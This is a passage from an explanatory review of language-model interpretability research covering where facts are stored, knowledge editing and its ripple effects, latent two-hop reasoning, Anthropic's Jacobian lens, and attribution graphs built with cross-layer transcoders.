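3. In the skipped layers, use the vectors for "Bill Gates", so that anything the rest of the sentence reads there concerns the wrong person.
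4. Check whether the model still answers "German".

The search starts from the initial vectors and skips as many layers as it can at each step. In the example, jumping to layer 4 gives "German" but jumping to layer 5 gives "English", so layer 4 becomes part of the path. The next jump reaches layer 8. The aim is a minimal path, where dropping any layer would lose the answer. To find alternative paths, the researchers repeated the search without requiring it to finish by the layer that lock had identified.

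They did this for 2,000 prompts in each of two models. The step counts in the table include the initial vectors, so a six-step path uses five layers.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average steps in the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
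| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

For about a third of prompts, joining the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one still produced the right answer. The evidence that paths jump between distant layers is weaker for LLaMA, where two thirds of the main paths used every layer up to the end point.

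The vectors from the wrong person might have distorted these results, so Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without them. The average number of steps hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended about three or four layers later. So the number of layers a fact needs seems fairly stable, while the location of an alternative path depends partly on how researchers look for it.

Their search is also greedy, meaning it takes the longest jump available at each step and never goes back to try a shorter one. It can therefore miss paths, so the true amount of redundancy is probably higher. A bigger uncertainty is whether models ever use the alternative paths in normal operation. The experiment shows these paths work when researchers force the model to use them, but the paths could be leftovers from training.

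Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers. They directly show only that several layers have to process the name. Those layers may do different jobs. One might supply "German" while another prepares the name's vector or converts the result into a form that later layers can use. Hochman and colleagues think this could explain why tracing and editing disagree, since an edit could succeed at any necessary step, including one that doesn't store the fact.

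### What happens to related facts

If a model kept each fact in one place and consulted it whenever it was relevant, changing the fact would also change everything that follows from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test this. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then pass six kinds of test:

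- Logic: Prince is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling.
- Facts about the new answer: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- Facts that lead to the subject: the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has a sibling called Carminowe.
- Other names: Prince Roger Nelson also has this sibling.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister.
- Unrelated facts: Prince's mother is the same person as before.

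Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, ROME and two other methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66% on these questions. They did well when a question used another name for the subject, but much worse on most other tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, scoring 29 points higher than ROME in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. So the model could often work out the consequences of a fact, but editing its weights didn't lead it to do so.

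Newer editing methods haven't solved the problem. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* reports 2026 RippleEdits results for Qwen2.5-7B, in which ROME scored 0.15 out of 1 and the newer AlphaEdit scored 0.17. Retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 0.44. Similar tests show signs of progress, though. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), AlphaEdit scored around 0.4 on using edited facts in new contexts after 1,000 edits, while a method called GLIME scored high throughout.

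One explanation for these failures is that edits hide the old fact without removing it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, edited facts in three models with ROME and a related method, MEMIT. They then searched for a single set of weights in the edited layer that would undo many different edits when set to zero. The set contained 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights. Zeroing it made the model prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of edits that they hadn't used in the search. The set can't have supplied the answers to these unseen cases, so the model must have kept the original facts somewhere. In the two models they examined more closely, the edit seemed to produce a very strong signal that drew the attention of later layers away from the original facts.

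Training on many varied documents spreads a new fact further. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts by training it on 40,000 generated documents about each one. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the temperature also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. AlphaEdit mostly failed such tests. But the documents were based on descriptions that included some of the implications, so the model may not have worked out all of them itself.

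This kind of training, called fine-tuning, has its own problems. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes models that give the new answer after an update but still accept the old one when asked to check both. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four recent models on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. They then tested other facts up to five links away in a network of related facts. The models now gave wrong answers for over a third of the facts they had previously answered correctly, and errors were most common for facts with widely mentioned answers. A fact five links away rarely follows from the one that changed, so most of these errors are probably damage from the training. They suggest that facts share weights and that it is difficult to change one without disturbing others.

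### What "used a stored fact" can still mean

If a fact has no single location, saying that a model used it can still mean that the model needed information about the subject at some point in the computation to give its answer, but not that it looked the fact up in a particular MLP. Hochman and colleagues also tested this by letting a model process a name along its main path, then replacing the name's vectors with those of another person in all later layers. The model lost the correct answer in over 99% of cases. This shows that the answer depended on what the vectors contained, regardless of which weights had supplied it.

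We could do the same with the patient's question about warfarin and ibuprofen, by replacing the vectors for "ibuprofen" with those for a drug that is safe to take with warfarin. If the warning disappears, the model was using information about ibuprofen. But that information could be a memorised interaction between the two drugs, the fact that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, or its resemblance to aspirin.

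We could tell these apart by fine-tuning a copy of the model on documents in which ibuprofen has no effect on bleeding. If the copy no longer gives the warning and stops advising patients to avoid ibuprofen before surgery, both answers probably depended on the fact that ibuprofen affects bleeding. This test doesn't require us to know where the model stores that fact. However, the copy is a different model, and training may also have damaged the memorised interaction. We would need to check that the copy still gives correct warnings about other drugs and still answers unrelated questions about ibuprofen correctly.

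It is harder to show that a model didn't use a fact. If the model still gives the warning when we disable an MLP, that MLP may have contributed to the original answer, with self-repair now compensating for its loss. Measuring only the MLP's direct contribution would miss its effect on later layers.

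## Can unspoken intermediate facts be read and changed?

Some questions require a model to combine facts. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model can recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Lennon's wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question, the simplest kind of multi-hop question, and call Lennon the bridge entity because he connects the two facts. Models can often answer such questions without first writing the bridge entity.

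But as with the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen, a model may have memorised the answer instead of combining facts, since many web pages mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together. The difference matters most when an answer is wrong. If the model combined two facts, correcting the faulty one should fix the answer, but if it memorised the answer, correcting either fact may not change it.

### Combining invented facts

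In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out memorisation by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about 693 fictional couples. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question was where Russ's spouse was born.

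For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 couples, for which the training data included only the separate facts. The models knew these facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the researchers could check, the correct city was about as probable as a city from another couple's answer.

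The fixed order in which a model runs through its layers is one possible reason, but it doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 and Russ's marriage in layer 20, it has already passed the layer that could supply the city by the time it finds Hay. But if facts were spread randomly across layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%. The models also failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24.

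The models could, however, combine two invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or were in the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often identify the creator of Kevin's favourite language. It can't have memorised the link between Kevin and Python's creator, because the researchers made up the fact about Kevin.

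Models can combine facts without stating the intermediate one, but they don't do it reliably, and it's unclear why facts from the original training are easier to use. Perhaps models store these facts in several places, as the alternative paths found by Hochman and colleagues suggest, which would make one copy more likely to be in the right position. Balesni and colleagues also warn that success on real questions can be misleading, since the two facts may have appeared together in the training data.

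### Answers that appear before the steps

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that on longer questions, the bridge entity often does not appear in a model's internal vectors before the answer, even though we might expect that order if the model combines facts. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. When Llama had learned all the separate facts, it answered 59% of the two-hop questions correctly but only 41% of the four-hop ones.

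The researchers then used a method called Patchscopes to look inside the models on questions the models had answered correctly. It copies a vector from the question into a second prompt, which contains descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". The vector replaces a placeholder at the end of this prompt, and the model continues by describing whatever the vector represents. If it describes John Lennon, Lennon is readable at the point the vector was copied from.

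They recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became readable, both at the subject's name and at the last token of the question. These are the averages for four-hop questions in Llama, which has 32 layers:

| Entity | At the subject's name | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| First bridge entity | 5.6 | 19.4 |
| Second bridge entity | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| Third bridge entity | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Final answer | 4.6 | 4.2 |

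At the last token, the entities become readable in the opposite order from how a person would work them out. The answer is readable there even before the first bridge entity is readable at the subject's name. Two-hop questions didn't show this reversed order. Earlier studies were mostly limited to such questions, which may be why they concluded that models work step by step.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a question's wording can activate likely answers in the early layers, somewhat like intuition, and that later layers select among them. For example, a question about a continent has only a few possible answers. But a readable answer may have no effect on the output. When the researchers corrupted vectors in the early layers, GPT-J's answers depended more on the last few tokens than on the subject's name, whereas Llama's depended much more on the name. The early guess therefore seems to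 matter more in GPT-J, the weaker model. Readings from early layers are noisy, although the result for Llama's four-hop questions held after the researchers filtered out doubtful ones.

The order in which entities become readable is therefore a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. A better test is to change the bridge entity inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match.

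### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that can both read and change such entities (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

The J-lens improves on an older method, the logit lens, which takes a vector from the middle of the network and converts it into words as if it had come from the final layer. The logit lens works fairly well for late layers, but it often produces gibberish for earlier layers because they represent information differently. The J-lens translates the vector into the form used by the final layer before converting it into words.

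The translation is a table of numbers, *J*, with a separate table for each layer. Each entry measures how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes slightly. If raising the earlier number by 0.01 raises the final one by 0.02, the entry is 2. Mathematicians call such a table a Jacobian. The researchers computed it for 1,000 pieces of text and took the average:

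*J = average of (change in the final vector at this or a later position ÷ small change in this layer's vector)*

In any one text, the table partly reflects how the model uses a concept in that sentence. Averaging over many texts leaves the concept's general tendency to make the model write certain words. The average includes later positions because a model may use a concept well before it writes the word for it, or may never write the word.

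To read a vector *h*, the researchers calculate:

*lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))*

Here *J · h* is the translated vector. The other steps are the same ones the model applies to its final vector: *norm* rescales it, *W_U* gives every token a score, and *softmax* converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the ones this vector would, on average, make the model more likely to write.

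The same calculation gives every token its own direction in each layer. The researchers use these directions to replace one concept with another, such as "spider" with "ant". They first measure how much of each direction the vector contains, which they call its lens coordinates, and then exchange the two amounts:

*new h = h + V · (swapped coordinates − original coordinates)*

*V* contains the two directions. Suppose the vector has 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant". The swap subtracts 4 units of "spider", adds 4 units of "ant", and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

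### From spider to ant

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which it completed with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens ranked "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model answered "6".

The swap changed the answer to the number of legs on an ant, so the model must have looked up the number from the animal the vector represented. A memorised link between spinning webs and the number 8 should not have produced that answer on its own. The model may also have memorised that link, but if so, the link was too weak to override the swap.

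Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the model's top answer became the correct one for the replacement. Swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap could also succeed because the direction for "spider" might partly overlap with the direction for "8", and the one for "ant" with "6", so that swapping the animals also swaps the answers. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the bridge entities with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the bridge entities took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number.

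Another experiment makes the overlap explanation even less likely. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, main language and continent, the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The same swap produced all three answers, so it can't have worked by inserting one particular answer.

They found something similar in the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top in that order through the layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7, and replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition in a form that the J-lens can't detect.

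### Which part of the vector matters?

A model may represent "China" in several ways at once, and the J-lens can detect only some of them. To find out which ones affect the answer, the researchers first derived a vector for China without using the lens. They averaged the model's vectors over many prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts they were studying.

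They split the result into two parts. One was the closest match they could build from 25 lens directions, and the other was everything left over. The lens-aligned part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, a measure of how much the numbers in the vectors vary. They then swapped concepts in 90 two-hop prompts using one part at a time:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
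|---|---|
| The lens-aligned part | 61% |
| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The lens-aligned part, though smaller, had by far the larger effect. The last row suggests that the rest had an effect because later layers used it to rebuild the new concept in a form the J-lens can read, and that holding the lens coordinates fixed prevented this. However, holding them fixed also keeps the original concept in place, where it continues to favour the original answer. So the experiment shows that the lens-aligned part usually determines the answer when the two parts conflict, but it doesn't rule out that the model could answer from the other part alone.

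### Removing the intermediate facts

The researchers also tested what Sonnet 4.5 can do without these concepts. At each position, they removed the ten most active lens directions from the vector, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that were among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the procedure wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying its answer.

The model normally answered nearly all the two-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to near zero when the researchers removed the directions across the widest range of layers. The removal hardly changed its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, or on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a supplied passage. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

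When Gurnee and colleagues removed the concepts, the model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. This result is harder to explain, because they describe recalling a single fact as "automatic", meaning that it doesn't need those concepts. If trivia questions test simple recall, the result contradicts their account.

A few explanations could reconcile the two results. MMLU lists the possible answers, and recognising the right one may be easier than producing it. Many trivia questions also describe something indirectly, so a model may need to identify it before recalling anything about it. Or the procedure may have removed the answer itself, since a name could become active several words before the model outputs it, when it isn't yet among the ten most likely next tokens.

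A direct test would be to ask the two halves of each two-hop question separately, with the same directions removed. If the model still answers both correctly, for example that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs, the difficulty lies in combining the facts. Until this test is run, the claim that simple recall doesn't depend on these concepts is doubtful, at least when the model has to produce the answer itself.

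### Present but unused, used but absent

Seeing a concept in the J-lens doesn't show that the model used it for the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without naming the language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-lens and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about as prominent in the J-lens in both tasks, but swapping it changed only the choice of author.

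A model can also use information that the J-lens doesn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens unless the researchers asked how long a line was or asked a question that depended on the length.

Someone who only reads the lens could therefore think the model is using a concept when it isn't, or miss a concept it is using. Swapping concepts guards against the first mistake, because swapping one the model isn't using shouldn't change the answer. It helps less with the second, because the lens may not show the missed concept, so there may be nothing to swap.

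### What the lens misses

The basic J-lens has one direction per token, so it can represent only concepts with single-token names. For example, it shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". This is a serious limitation for medicine, where many drug names probably take several tokens. Even when each concept has its own token, the lens produces only a list. A list containing "warfarin", "ibuprofen" and "bleeding" wouldn't show whether the model represents the combination as causing bleeding or preventing it.

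The researchers partly solved the problem of longer names with a variant called the template lens. They had Claude write short passages leading up to a chosen word and stopping just before it, then averaged the model's vectors at the end of those passages to get a direction for the whole word. When they asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and replaced the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". But each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, and someone must choose the words in advance. The readings also sometimes show the final answer instead of the intermediate concept.

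Swaps also fail often. In a larger test with 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases, while number-word swaps never worked at normal strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model might handle these concepts elsewhere, or the lens might have the wrong direction for them. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use a fact.

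The lens also leaves most of the model's internal state unexplained. At a typical position, about 25 lens directions are active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, cautions that this figure doesn't measure how much information they carry. As the swaps show, a small part of a vector can have a large effect on the answer. But the figure means the lens can't list all the facts behind an answer. Readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and the researchers can't interpret some of the later ones.

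### Outside criticism

One objection is that the method is partly circular. The J-lens finds directions that make the model more likely to write certain words, so it's unsurprising that changing them affects what the model writes. *J-Space* makes this point about experiments in which the model reports a concept that researchers have inserted. The objection is weaker for the two-hop results, because the direction for "ant" was chosen for its effect on the word "ant", and the model has to take a further step to get from it to "6".

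In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) concluded from a mathematical analysis that the lens mixes predictions of text the model will write soon with concepts it is using. If "bleeding" appeared while a model was answering the patient's question about ibuprofen, it could be a reason for the advice or just the next word of the warning. Yan and colleagues propose a way to separate the two and report that it makes correct intermediate concepts much easier to read. Gurnee and colleagues had tried versions of the lens that counted only present or only future effects, and found that their main results held.

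It is also unclear which models the method works on. The main experiments used Anthropic's own large models, whose weights are not public. *J-Space* applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with a similar sentence about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, whereas the logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26. This reproduced the reading but not the swap. According to invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic published, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, replicated some of the findings on another open model. A forum post, *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failure on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the results depend on a model's size.

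In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda writes that the lens clearly reveals something significant inside models, but that it is easy to read too much into such results after the fact. The risk is particularly high with lists of words, because a reader who already knows that the answer involves a spider will notice "spider" and may overlook the words around it. The swaps are more convincing because the researchers could specify the expected answer before running them.

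## How much of the computation behind one answer can be mapped?

The Jacobian lens lists concepts active inside a model, but it doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that tries to map these connections in an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the words of a prompt to one word of the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build such a graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

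### Replacing the MLPs

A useful map needs parts that people can understand. Neurons are usually hard to understand because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It has a very large number of units, called features, but only a few are active at a time.

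Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

*feature activation = JumpReLU(encoder weights · residual stream)*

*imitated MLP output = sum of (activation × decoder weights) over all features in this layer and earlier ones*

JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. Training brings the imitated MLP outputs closer to the real ones while keeping the number of active features low. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly and check which words it makes more likely. For example, one feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might raise the probability of "Austin".

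Replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. This figure covers only tokens that the original predicted correctly with 80% confidence or less, so it leaves out the easiest cases.

### Building the graph

To study one answer, the researchers adjust the copy until it matches the original on that prompt:

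1. Run the original model on the prompt.
2. At every position and layer, calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation, and add this difference back as a constant. These constants are called error nodes.
3. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from every other, at their values in the original run. Do the same for the factors that rescale the vectors.

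The adjusted copy now gives exactly the same output as the original. This match doesn't show how good the transcoder is because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture.

With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple multiplication:

*edge from A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B*

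The input to a feature is the sum of the edges leading into it. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" receives 2.0 from "Texas" features, 1.2 from features for saying a capital city, and 0.8 from error nodes. Its total input is 4.0, and we can explain the 80% that comes from features.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore each edge's sign and convert its weight into a share, so that the inputs to each node add up to 100%. To measure a node's influence on the answer, they multiply the shares along each path from the node to the answer and add up the results. If "say Austin" supplies 50% of the input to the answer, and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", that path gives "Texas" an influence of 20%. A direct edge from "Texas" to the answer with a share of 10% would raise this to 30%. The researchers keep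 only the most influential nodes.

Pruning makes a graph readable but loses information. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes, and features still in the graph accounted for 70% of the important inputs. Keeping 236 nodes raised that share to 87%. The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes", such as one for features related to Texas.

### Testing the graph on the original model

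A graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the original and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Some of these checks are weaker than they seem. The researchers apply each change across a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, so effects on features within the range automatically agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed during their tests and usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

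### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features for saying a capital. The "Texas" features and the features for saying a capital together activate "say Austin". Direct edges also connect "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas", so the model both combines two facts and uses a memorised association.

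The tests on the original model support the two-step route. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

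As in the spider example, the memorised shortcut was too weak to override the swap. This doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate "California". Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger signal.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations also found both the Texas step and the shortcut in Gemma 2 2B, an open model much smaller than Haiku (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, 2025). *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 100 such questions, half about US states and half about countries, and found features for the intermediate place in 99 of the graphs. Suppressing these features made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. This held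 even for questions the model got wrong, so a model can take the right intermediate step and still give the wrong answer.

### An unstated diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also described a patient to Haiku: a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Haiku for one other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances, and its second choice was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name.

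In the graph, the symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, which then activate features for its other signs. Pregnancy has by far the strongest effect on the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing diagnosis, are also active. The unstated diagnosis of preeclampsia affected which question Haiku chose. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer became decreased appetite, which is common in the competing disorders.

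This was a textbook case, and another was less clear. For a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Its features for heart failure received input from the swelling and breathlessness, as a doctor might expect. But features for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, also contributed to the question, and they received only weak input from any of the symptoms. The graph shows which diagnoses contributed, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each one.

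### Familiar names and invented answers

Models sometimes invent an answer when they have no relevant fact to recall. But Haiku correctly declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it has no information about him. The graph for this prompt contains "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Other features, which respond to unfamiliar names, strengthen these features.

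When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku outputs "basketball". Activating these "known" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin made it output a seemingly random sport.

This helps explain a real error. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It seems to have recognised Karpathy's name, which weakened its default refusal, and then guessed a plausible title.

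The account is incomplete, however. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many of the effects required unusually strong interventions. An ordinary graph would also leave out part of this mechanism, because it includes only active features, and the Jordan example depends on the "can't answer" features being inactive or weak. The researchers found this by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

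### How much is missing?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they still cover only a small part of the model's computation.

One reason is that the transcoder's imitation is imperfect. For Haiku, its average error was 21.7% on a normalised scale, compared with 11.5% for the smaller test model. The effect on a graph can be larger, because a path from the prompt to the answer may pass through several imperfect steps. Ameisen and colleagues measure this in two ways:

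- The completeness score is the share of inputs that come from features and not from error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes.
- The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be followed all the way back to the words of the prompt.

One of the researchers' example graphs for the test model scored 0.80 for completeness but only 0.61 for replacement, so 39% of the influence on the answer began in an error node, which has no label and no inputs to trace. Some graphs are much worse. When the researchers gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

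Error nodes also make it hard to show that a step is absent, because the model may have taken it in a way the transcoder didn't capture.

### Why the model looked there

The original graphs show what information attention moved, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but not to the fact that the war ended in 1945.

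This matters a great deal when a model answers from documents in its prompt. A graph might show that a drug warning came from the third retrieved page, but not why the model used that page and ignored another that contradicted it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly solved this. An attention head decides where to read by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. If we write both as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

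*attention score = sum of (query feature × key feature × weight for that pair) + bias and error terms*

The largest terms show which pairs contributed most to the model's attention. For "Aunt Sally", a feature at "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed it from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to 1945 because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice.

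The method still has gaps. A head's attention to one position also depends on the scores of all the others, and researchers have to search by hand for the important competing positions. To make the method work, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a different kind of feature, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt they studied.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, February 2026) still described the field as lacking tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. Another approach is to retrain the model so that its attention is simpler, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did with GPT-2. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the effects that attention carried took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the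 ordinary model. But a graph of the retrained model may not show how the original works.

### Is the copy faithful?

A transcoder can produce the same outputs as an MLP by a different process. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the adjusted copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The differences grew substantially over later layers. However, the graphs predicted fairly well which features would affect which others in the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore more reliable for finding important connections than for predicting exactly what a change will do many layers later.

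Cross-layer features can also hide real steps. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but the original model may have needed those steps. Hochman and colleagues found that models often process a name over several layers, which suggests that this is a real concern.

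The lookup table that Lindsey and colleagues found in one of these graphs, when Haiku added 36 and 59, may be partly a product of the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Transcoders can break such a shape into many separate features. Still, suppressing the lookup table's features did change the model's answers.

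*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a replacement by how well the whole replaced model reproduces the original's predictions, not only by how closely it imitates each MLP. But Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) found in *CLT-Forge* that directly optimising the replacement score gave unstable results, so they still train transcoders to imitate each MLP's output.

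### Cheaper graphs

Draye and colleagues' software, also called CLT-Forge, has made the method much easier for outsiders to use. The team used it to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on that model and GPT-2. These scores are higher than those for Ameisen and colleagues' example graph, but the models and prompts differ, and CLT-Forge still treats attention patterns as fixed. Researchers can also build graphs for several small open models with a library Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

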